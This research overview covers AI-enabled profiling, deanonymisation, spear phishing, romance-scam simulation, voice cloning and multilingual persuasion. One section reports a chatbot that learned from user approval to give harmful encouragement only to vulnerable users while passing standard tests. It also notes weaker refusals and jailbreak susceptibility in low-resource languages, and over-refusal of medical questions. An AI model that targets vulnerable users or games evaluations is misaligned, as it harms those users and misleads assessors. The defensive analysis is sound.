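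In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from records in a US health survey, which let them check a model's guesses against known answers. Claude played 240 of these users and talked to GPT-5.4 about their troubles. In a separate step, GPT-5.4 tried to infer 21 attributes of the user from each transcript. It found enough evidence to guess 43% of the attributes, and 76.5% of its first guesses were right. It therefore recovered about a third of the attributes overall (0.43 × 0.765 ≈ 0.33).

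Real people would probably reveal different attributes from the simulated users. The simulated users revealed about as many as clients in real counselling transcripts did, but the severity of their depression came up in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% of the real ones. Their sex came up in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones.

Models also guess when they have little information about a person. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's home. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims about the person went beyond the evidence. Unsupported claims counted even if they were true, and nobody can describe a stranger's home without inventing something, so these figures are not error rates. But a chatbot with a memory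 could store such guesses and later treat them as facts. In a small pilot with two invented people, nine of the 12 models steadily accumulated guesses, and those that did so fastest rarely removed any.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, which can search the web and work through many steps, could identify the people behind online accounts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and hid the links, names and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. Of the names it gave, 90% were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

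These users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to identify than most people who post anonymously. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. They judged that the agent identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, but they could not fully verify the matches.

A larger test instead started with a known person and searched about 89,000 accounts for theirs. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts it was looking for. An older technique that doesn't use language models found 0.1%.

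A wrong answer can do as much damage as a right one. If someone used such a system to find and harass the writer of an anonymous post, they would harass an uninvolved person each time it identified the wrong writer.

### Collecting a person's public traces

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI agent could find out about a person from only a name and a workplace. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. When the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, and 93% of them were correct. Human experts found about 15 facts each in 18 minutes, all correct.

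The agent's profile would therefore contain about 89 true facts and seven false ones. With GPT-4.1, it found slightly more facts, but about 21 of them were false. The researchers chose academics as a worst case because unusually large amounts of reliable information about them are online. A profile of a bus driver, for example, would probably contain much less.

People often agree with what a model infers about them. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), participants gave inferences drawn from their social media an average rating of 4.73 out of 5. Only 14 people took part, though, and people tend to accept general descriptions of themselves as accurate.

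Most of these facts are not weak points. An employer's name or a list of publications helps a criminal only if it makes a false message easier to believe. Researchers can test this by sending people such a message.

### From a profile to a click

Phishing is sending a message that pretends to come from a trustworthy source, usually to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 30% to 44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by GPT. The rate was 19% to 28% for ordinary phishing emails and 69% to 79% for emails based on an expert method.

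A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested an AI system that also researched its targets. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups:

| Email | How it was personalised | Clicked |
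|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | Mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One text about research jobs for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI | Used a profile that the AI had compiled | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | Used the same kind of profile | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind a result of 54% could be from about 35% to 73%. The AI clearly did better than the ordinary email, but it could be much better or much worse than the experts, even though they tied in this test.

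The experiment also doesn't show what the profiles added, because nobody received an email that the AI had written without using a profile. The experts did just as well knowing only that they were writing to students and researchers. But in the AI groups, about 40% of those who explained their reactions said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Participants had made profiling easier by giving their university and field when they signed up.

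Between the two experiments, the click rate for AI emails rose, but the rate for expert emails fell by at least 15 percentage points, so differences in the participants and the emails probably explain some of AI's apparent progress in catching up with experts. The saving in labour is clearer. Researching a person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated system did both for about four cents.

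Older people are a frequent target of fraud. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California and sent each of them one to three AI-written emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. One was an 85-year-old retired doctor who had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

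The study had no younger participants and no emails written by people, so it can't show that age made anyone more vulnerable or that AI wrote more effective emails. The 11% figure also isn't evidence that older people are safer than the students, more than half of whom clicked, because the older volunteers received emails from shared templates rather than ones built on personal profiles. In all these experiments, a click was only the first step, and many people who click would stop before entering a password or sending money.

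### A week of friendly messages

In a romance scam, the criminal spends weeks or months becoming a victim's friend or partner before asking for money, often for a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the friendship stage with 22 volunteers, who believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online.

Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent posing as one. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the humans persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one described it as a very good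 listener.

In a group of 22, those percentages represent 10 people and 4, a difference of six. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some people may simply have preferred the productivity app. Another 10 people joined the study but dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to it.

The human partners had six hours of training and did the task as part of their normal jobs, whereas real scammers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The experiment shows that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week and then get a small favour, but it is weak evidence that AI would outperform a working scammer.

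Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as translating and drafting replies. None described an AI running the whole friendship stage, partly because forced labour was still cheaper. The interviews also showed that scammers look for people who have money, are lonely and lack scepticism, and soon drop anyone who replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts.

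### Learning which users to exploit

A model can also learn to pick out vulnerable people without anyone asking it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a small Llama model on the approval of simulated users:

1. The model replies to a user who describes a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs.
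2. Another model, playing the user, gives the reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. The researchers train the first model towards the replies that won approval and away from those that didn't.
4. They repeat the process with the updated model.

In one version of the test, 98% of users approved of sound advice, while 2% approved when the model encouraged the harmful thing they wanted to do. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour among the 2% and treated everyone else properly.

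Training a chatbot to win users' approval can teach it to give vulnerable users harmful encouragement while giving other users sound advice. Suppose, for example, that 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while among vulnerable users 30% approve of sound advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement.

| The model's behaviour | Average approval |
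|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2% |

Targeting scores only 1.2 points higher, but training adjusts the model after individual conversations, and the harmful reply scores much higher in those with vulnerable users. Targeting requires only a clue in the text that distinguishes vulnerable users from others, not a concept of vulnerability or an intention to exploit it. In the experiment, the vulnerable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when this wasn't stated explicitly.

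The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, because those tests didn't contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. Even a tester who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). An assessor should therefore include users who seem lonely, dependent or easily led, and compare the chatbot's responses to them with its responses to other users.

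The users in this experiment were programs that gave approval according to rules the researchers had chosen. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people from the same period, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating their answers. This supports the idea that models learn to win approval dishonestly, but a model usually has no information about its paid raters, so it can't single out the gullible ones.

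The later experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how well a newer model, GPT-5.4, recognises vulnerability. The model judged correctly whether a simulated user's distress was low, moderate or serious 64.8% of the time, against about 33% for random guessing. It did worse at judging how often users had social or emotional support, with 39.6% of its first guesses right. A lack of such support is close to the loneliness that romance scammers look for. Asking a model to label a trait may underestimate how well it could be trained to find weak points, since the Llama model only had to learn which users would reward which reply.

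### Right 90% of the time and mostly wrong

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 2% of people would send money to a stranger they met online, and a detector is right about 90% of those people and 90% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would send money | 180 | 20 | 200 |
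| Would not | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right, or 15.5%. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = a × p ÷ (a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p))

Here a is the detector's accuracy and p is the share of people who have the trait. Overall accuracy is a poor guide by itself, because a detector that never flagged anyone would be right 98% of the time.

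A detector that flags only the clearest cases can make fewer false accusations, but it will miss more people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one in 10,000 anonymous accounts had a match to find, a cautious system would find about 9% of the matches, and 90% of its answers would be right. In a million accounts, that means nine correct names and one wrong one. But the researchers tested only 5,000 accounts that had no match, far too few to measure an error rate of one in a million.

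A scammer may not mind if most of the people on the flagged list were flagged wrongly. Picking targets at random finds one willing victim in 50, while working from the list finds one in about six. Most of the 980 people flagged wrongly will ignore the message or stop replying, and the scammer moves on. Screening is worthwhile when each victim takes weeks of a worker's time. If AI makes that work cheap enough, scammers will have less need to screen. At four cents an email, writing to all 10,000 people would cost $400 and would also reach the 20 willing victims the detector missed.

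A regulator has to count the 980 people flagged by mistake, whom the scammer ignores. All of them receive an unwanted approach, and some may lose money even though they are not generally vulnerable. The same errors matter if a bank uses the detector to protect its customers. An extra warning before a payment would be a small nuisance to the 980 and might protect many of the 180 people flagged correctly. Freezing all 1,160 accounts would lock out more than five people who needed no protection for each one who did, and would still leave 20 vulnerable customers exposed. Before approving such a system, a regulator should ask what share of its flags are correct among the people it will actually screen, and what will happen to those it flags by mistake.

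## Testing voice and video

Nearly all the conversations in the experiments so far were typed, but chatbots now also talk aloud and phone people. Speech limits how many facts a chatbot can convey in a minute, which should make the chatbot less persuasive. But a voice also carries tone, and it can imitate someone the listener trusts.

### How a chatbot gets a voice and a face

Some voice chatbots use separate programs to transcribe speech, write a reply and read it aloud. The language model that writes the reply receives only the transcript, including any mistakes, so it can't detect whether someone said "great" happily or sarcastically. A single model that processes sound directly can detect the difference, and it saves the time spent on transcription.

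Delay matters because people usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns in conversation. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said its earlier chains had taken an average of 2.8 or 5.4 seconds to answer, depending on the model. GPT-4o, which handled sound directly, took 0.32 seconds. A chain can also be much faster than those early ones if each program starts before the previous one finishes, so the caller hears the first words of a reply while the model is still writing the rest.

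To add a face, another program uses a picture of a person and the chatbot's speech to generate video in which the mouth and head move in time with the words. For a live call, the program has to produce each frame in a few hundredths of a second.

DeepDebater, an experimental system for competitive policy debate, uses teams of AI agents to research and write its speeches, cross-examinations and rebuttals. Separate programs then read the finished text aloud and animate a talking portrait. DeepDebater consistently won simulated debates, but the judge was another AI. Debate coaches also preferred its arguments and evidence to human-written ones, but that preference doesn't show whether the voice or the face helped.

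Voice chatbots can already handle important calls, such as job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and the people hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and produced more information relevant to hiring. The AI wasn't trying to persuade applicants, but the ability to draw information out of strangers is also useful for finding their weak points.

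### Political phone calls to 4,300 people

Ethan Busby and colleagues, at Brigham Young University and Purdue University, used AI callers to study whether a man's voice is more persuasive than a woman's. Research on human speakers often finds that women are less politically persuasive on average, but men and women may choose different words, so it is hard to tell whether listeners are reacting to the voice or the words. With an AI, the researchers could change the voice and keep the instructions the same.

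Two press accounts, Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* (2026) and Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), describe the procedure.

1. In May and June 2025, about 4,300 US adults answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about aid to the poor.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the two topics and a caller with a male or female voice. They balanced the groups by gender and party.
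3. The AI phoned for two to three minutes. It asked about the person's position and then gave several arguments for the opposite one.
4. The researchers measured the person's views again.

The caller was a chain of programs built around GPT-4o, with 14 synthetic voices in various accents.

On average, opinions moved towards the side the AI argued for, according to Век. Half the participants discussed defence and half discussed aid, so everyone received a persuasive call. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore include changes in opinion that the arguments didn't cause, which a control group accounts for.

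The voice's gender made no meaningful difference overall. If half the participants heard a male voice and half a female one, and their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 1.5 points either way. So a large gap between male and female voices is unlikely, at least for calls like these.

The topic did matter, as people changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor. The researchers assigned topics at random, so differences between the people in the two groups probably don't explain this. The AI may have had better arguments about defence, or people may have held weaker views on it. Women also changed their views more than men did. Gender can't be randomly assigned, so another difference between the men and women, such as their opinions before the call, could explain this result.

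The finding about voices may have an exception. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and none for male voices. Век calls the penalty small and says it came from an exploratory subgroup analysis. Splitting 4,300 people by topic, side and voice leaves about 540 in each group. Assuming the same standard deviation, the interval for a difference between two such groups would be about 3 points either way, so a small penalty would be hard to measure. This result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it to choose a voice.

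The experiment can't show whether a phone call persuades better or worse than a typed chat, because nobody had the same conversation in text. Comparing it with the typed experiments wouldn't settle this either, because those used different models and issues and had much longer conversations.

The study also doesn't show what a covert caller could do. The researchers told participants in advance that they would be dealing with an AI, although the caller did not repeat this. The warning may have helped the AI, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. Participants had also agreed to be called, whereas someone who picks up an unexpected call can hang up within seconds.

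### Why speech should reduce AI's lead

In the contest with expert humans, the AI's replies averaged 294 words. At about 150 words a minute, a reply of that length would take almost two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to a caller for that long without interrupting.

Human persuaders can also produce words faster by speaking than by typing. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, or 34 words a minute, and they can talk more than four times as fast. The table compares six typed replies with a 14-minute call in which each side speaks for half the time.

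| Persuader | Words in six typed replies | Words in seven minutes of speech |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 × 294 = 1,764 | 7 × 150 = 1,050 |
| Elite debater | 6 × 54 = 324 | 7 × 150 = 1,050 |

Moving from text to speech cuts the AI's word count by about 40% and more than triples the debater's. If the AI wins by producing more words, its lead should shrink a lot in speech and might disappear, as it did when the AI typed at human speed.

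Counting claims instead of words makes the prediction less certain. When the AI had to be brief, it made a fact-checkable claim about every 29 words, compared with about every 60 for coached debaters. At those rates, the AI would make about 36 claims in seven minutes of speech and the debater about 17. But the slowed-down AI also made more than twice as many claims as the debaters and was only about as persuasive. Listeners also can't go back over a claim they missed, so a dense argument may lose some of its effect when spoken.

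A short call leaves even less room for facts. In three minutes, a chatbot that speaks half the time can say about 225 words, fewer than in one of its typed replies in the contest, so it would have to choose a few good points. Knowing what the listener cares about might then help more than it did in long typed conversations, but this is an untested guess.

There is some evidence that a chatbot can persuade people with few spoken words. Moore and colleagues, who traced people's beliefs message by message, also ran a spoken version with 24 people. The conversations lasted four turns, with each audio clip capped at 30 seconds, so the chatbot could say about 300 words in total. It still changed people's views significantly more than the control conversations did. But participants could read a transcript as they talked, so some of the persuasion may have come from reading. The sample was also too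 small for a useful comparison with the typed version.

A proper test would randomly assign people to type or talk with the same model. It could give both groups the same amount of time, to measure what a campaign could achieve in a ten-minute call, or the same words, to measure the effect of the voice itself. The two versions could give opposite results, because a voice might make each sentence more persuasive but leave time for far fewer sentences.

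### Tone, likeness and a face

Some research on human speakers suggests that the voice itself adds to persuasion. *How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019) describes four experiments on people who tried to persuade others by changing how they spoke, for example in pitch or volume. These changes worked, even though people often resist a speaker whose words are obviously meant to persuade them. A chatbot could do the same if its speech program can control these features well.

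A voice may also persuade better if it resembles the listener's own. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research by Kimberly Hyun on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and volume. Hyun's team compared the voices of entrepreneurs and investors in more than 7,000 pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank*, and found that pitches were more successful when the voices were similar. Timbre may not have been the cause, since people who sound alike may also share a background, but the team found the same pattern in four experiments with advertisements.

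The university's article also says that people are more likely to comply with voices that sound like someone they know and trust. That claim goes further than the measurements the article describes, which concern how similar a voice's timbre is to the listener's own, not whether the listener takes the speaker for someone they trust.

An AI voice may also sound too much like the listener's own. A researcher who studies such voices told the science magazine Nautilus that the AI voices in the team's experiments did not sound exactly like the participants. Many people find their own voice embarrassing or creepy, and the researcher thought people might react badly if they learned that companies were using familiar voices on purpose.

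No single voice works best everywhere. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Hu, Yu and Liang (2025) report five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot phone calls. They varied features such as emotional tone and how old the voice sounded, and argue that companies have to match the voice to the situation. An assessor who tests a chatbot with only one voice could underestimate its effect, because a company that makes thousands of calls a day can keep trying other voices.

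*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some could only type, while others talked to either an engaging voice or a more distant, professional one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who typed expressed more emotion and revealed more about themselves than people who talked.

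Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, so the results may not hold for those who didn't. The trial also didn't measure persuasion, but it gives reason to doubt that a voice automatically makes a chatbot better at getting people to reveal secrets. People may prefer to type about private matters, if only because nobody nearby can overhear them.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messaging. Another study they cite found that adding high-quality, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. These results suggest that a sympathetic face does not make a big difference to political opinions. They are less informative about romance scams, where a live video call could convince the victim that the other person exists.

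### Calls in a familiar voice

Voice cloning software can now copy a particular person's voice from a few seconds of audio. This lets a caller imitate a friend or relative and gain some of the trust people place in them.

In an early political case in January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. A political consultant had commissioned it. A suspicious voter could have exposed the recording by asking it a question, but a chatbot with a cloned voice can reply. Since 2024, US rules have required consent for political calls to mobile phones in an AI voice, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), though criminals are unlikely to seek it.

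Criminals use cloned voices to pose as relatives in trouble. A false story about a car accident is manipulation. A false kidnapping claim with a ransom demand is also coercion, even though there is no hostage. In both cases, the voice serves as evidence for the story and the caller needs few words, so the limit on spoken facts offers little protection.

Losses from voice-cloning scams are hard to estimate. The AI Downside's *AI Voice-Cloning Scams* (2026) cites a US Federal Trade Commission figure of about $3.5 billion lost to impostor scams in 2025. That covers every kind of impostor, including people who pretend to be from a bank and use no AI. Cloned voices would account for $35 million of the losses if their share were 1%, or $700 million if it were 20%. Victims may not know whether the voice they heard was cloned, so even careful reporting could get the share wrong.

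Listening carefully is a poor defence against cloned voices. If people could recognise a cloned voice 80% of the time, a criminal who called 1,000 families would still fool 200 of them. A parent who hears a child crying on a bad line may do worse than someone calmly comparing recordings. The AI Downside recommends hanging up and calling the relative back on a known number, or agreeing on a family code word in advance. Both checks work however good the imitation is, as long as the person is calm enough to use them.

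## Testing in more than one language

A chatbot that writes good Polish may still be less persuasive to Poles than to Americans, or may agree to something in Polish that it would refuse in English. An assessor therefore has to test the chatbot's fluency, persuasiveness and safeguards in each language. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others, because they depend on different parts of a model's training.

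### What carries over from English

Models become fluent in a language mainly through general training on text. If only 1% of ten trillion words were in Polish, the model would still train on 100 billion Polish words, and it can reuse much of what it learns from English. Models do worse in languages with less text online. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two open models in ten languages. One reply to a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama began in incomprehensible Telugu, then switched to English and explained where the actress Reese Witherspoon lives.

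A chatbot needs more than fluency in a language to persuade people who speak it. Chatbots persuade largely by supplying facts, so a model that writes perfect Polish but has little information about Polish hospitals will have fewer facts to use when arguing about hospital reform. It may also use a tone that Polish readers find rude or odd.

A model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in post-training. If the examples there are mainly in English, the model may refuse less reliably in other languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with tests in 23 languages. Models refused fewer harmful requests in "low-resource" languages, which have little training data. They often answered these requests even though their internal numbers held the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In most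 languages, a score based on those numbers was higher for a harmful request than for a harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Voters in three countries

The best-known persuasion experiments outside English are about elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on 2,306 Americans in late summer 2024, and on 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles shortly before their national elections in 2025. The Polish conversations were in Polish, and the published Canadian examples are in English. The procedure was similar in each country:

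1. The participant rates the two main candidates on a single scale, with strong support for one at 0 and for the other at 100.
2. They choose the issue that matters most to them and explain their views on it. In the US, half the participants chose a personal quality, such as integrity, instead.
3. The computer randomly assigns a chatbot that argues for one of the candidates. It receives the participant's answers and has instructions to be polite and factual.
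4. After a short conversation (three rounds in the US), the participant rates the candidates again.

In the US, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her when they discussed policy, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that opposing voters shifted by 10 points or more in many cases.

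Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how many percentage points more of them chose a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival's, with 95% intervals:

| Country | Left-leaning or centrist candidate | Right-leaning candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris: 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) | Trump: 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
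| Canada | Carney: 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | Poilievre: 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Trzaskowski: 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) | Nawrocki: 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These figures compare two groups that heard opposing arguments, so they combine the effects of both and are not directly comparable with results from experiments that had a neutral control group. Among Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, the share choosing Carney rose by 5.0 points, less than the 8.4-point difference between the groups.

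The researchers also told the Americans beforehand that the AI was neutral and explained its real purpose only afterwards. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people resist a chatbot they believe is biased against their side, so an openly partisan campaign chatbot might have less effect.

### Removing the facts, and checking them

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts. One compared Mark Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. According to Science in Poland, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Stopping the chatbot from personalising its arguments made no significant difference in Poland.

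The instruction banned reasoning and counter-evidence as well as facts, so the loss shows what facts and reasoning contribute together. A referee called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" in the article's peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). The loss was also less clear for voting intentions in Poland, where the differences between versions could have been due to chance.

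Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims in all three countries. Another AI with web access scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers checked its scores against human ratings. The gap between the two sides was 22.5 points in the US, 2.9 in Canada and 6.3 in Poland. Twelve other models showed the same pattern when they wrote opening replies to American participants. Research has found that right-leaning Americans share more misleading content. Czarnek suggests that models reproduce such inequalities in the information people share, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

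The Polish conversations were about as accurate as the Canadian ones, with average scores of roughly 79 and 81 under the standard instructions. Chatbots may be less accurate in other languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) audited ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and found that they made more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses contained a false claim or gave no answer. The news sources available in a language may affect these results as much as the language itself.

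### Why language doesn't explain the gap

The effects in Canada and Poland were similar, and both were much larger than those in the US. If Polish made people easier to persuade, the Canadian results should have resembled the American ones.

Effects also varied widely within the US. Lin and colleagues ran another experiment with 501 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the shifts in this experiment reached double digits. Most people had probably heard far less about the proposal than about Trump, so a chatbot could give them more new information.

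Lin and colleagues give prior exposure as one possible reason for the small effect in the presidential race. They also point out that the US had a two-party contest, and that the American chatbots had conflicting goals because they had to win over supporters of the rival candidate while also discouraging them from voting. Some of the models also differed, and political polarisation may have differed too. With this many differences between the experiments, nobody can tell how much language contributed, if at all.

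### A test that would isolate language

A better test would recruit people who are fluent in two languages and randomly choose which one each person uses. The model, issue and instructions would stay the same. Each language would need its own control group, because people may answer the same questionnaire differently in Polish and English:

effect of language = (persuaded − control, in Polish) − (persuaded − control, in English)

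Suppose the average second ratings are 57 in Polish and 60 in English for the persuaded groups, and 50 and 51 for the control groups. The persuasive effect is then 7 points in Polish and 9 in English, so the chatbot is 2 points less persuasive in Polish.

Such a test needs many participants because it compares two differences. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment for the first rating, the test needs about 3,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between those differences. Bilingual people may also differ from people who speak only one of the languages, who are more likely to depend on the chatbot's version of events.

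Even if the English and Polish results clearly differed, the cause would be uncertain. The model might argue less well in Polish, or readers might respond differently to the same argument. Adding a group that receives careful Polish translations of the English replies would help separate the two explanations.

*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which AI models negotiated with each other in different languages. In a game where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, models accepted offers less often in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English. Negotiations also took longer in every language other than English. A model can change its behaviour when only the language changes, but the experiment doesn't show how people would react.

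### Persuasion in Hebrew and in China

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) had 200 people discuss controversial policies with an AI or a human, entirely in Hebrew. Both changed opinions by similar amounts. If half the participants had talked to each, and the standard deviation were again 15 points, the confidence interval for the difference would be about 4 points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed an advantage for AI similar to the one over elite British debaters.

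A larger trial in China measured behavior. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in Shanghai and Anhui province. HPV is a virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and most Chinese families have to pay for the vaccine. The researchers randomly assigned parents by school class. Parents in half the classes got access to a chatbot that answered questions about the vaccine, and the others got only the usual local health campaigns.

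After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were bookings; only 1.3% of daughters in the chatbot group and 0.1% in the other group had received the injection. About half the parents in the chatbot group had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the other group.

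Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate did not differ reliably between the groups. As with the petitions, the chatbot may have mainly led already willing parents to act. Parents typically used it once, for about three minutes, and often asked about side effects, eligibility and cost. But the trial had no active control, so some of the effect could have come from extra attention or a reminder that the vaccine existed.

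Neither study had an English-speaking comparison group. The studies show that chatbots can influence people outside English-speaking countries, but not whether they do so more or less effectively than in English-speaking ones. Comparable trials in Hindi and Arabic are hard to find, so an assessor in Delhi or Cairo has to rely on evidence from elsewhere or run a new test.

### How far safeguards lag behind English

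In the joint exercise by government institutes, the models' protections were generally weaker in other languages than in English, but results in every language stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English ones. The tests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The models did worst at resisting these tricks. About half of the responses from at least one model were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, so weak protection is not limited to languages with little training data. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best one by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

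The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which are older than today's leading models. Some newer models have much smaller gaps. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language set-ups. The gap is only about two percentage points, but the number of harmful requests the model didn't refuse ranged from 5 to 26 in a thousand. The comparison involved Spanish and Chinese, which have plenty of training data, so it provides little evidence about Somali or Telugu.

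*SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which tests open models in Somali, cites earlier research that found GPT-4 was easier to misuse in low-resource languages. Open models are a particular concern because an operator can run an old version indefinitely, even after its developer has fixed the problem in a new one.

Refusal rates are also harder to measure outside English. Vij and colleagues found that an AI judge and human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often a model gave a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge accepted the warning as enough. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, the models tended to refuse indirectly, so a program that searches for a blunt "no" could undercount refusals. An assessor needs fluent speakers to read at least a sample of the replies.

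A model can also refuse too much. *HealMed* (2026) measured how often models refused ordinary medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English. Those rates amount to only eight refusals in Zulu and six in Swahili if each language had the same number of questions. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A company that fixes weak safeguards by making its model refuse more should check that the model still answers ordinary medical questions in languages such as Zulu.

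### When the operator doesn't speak the victim's language

The instructions that Lin and colleagues published for their Polish chatbots are in English. One version has a blank for the name of the language the model should use. The researchers had a Polish colleague, but a fraudster who knew no Polish could use the same method.

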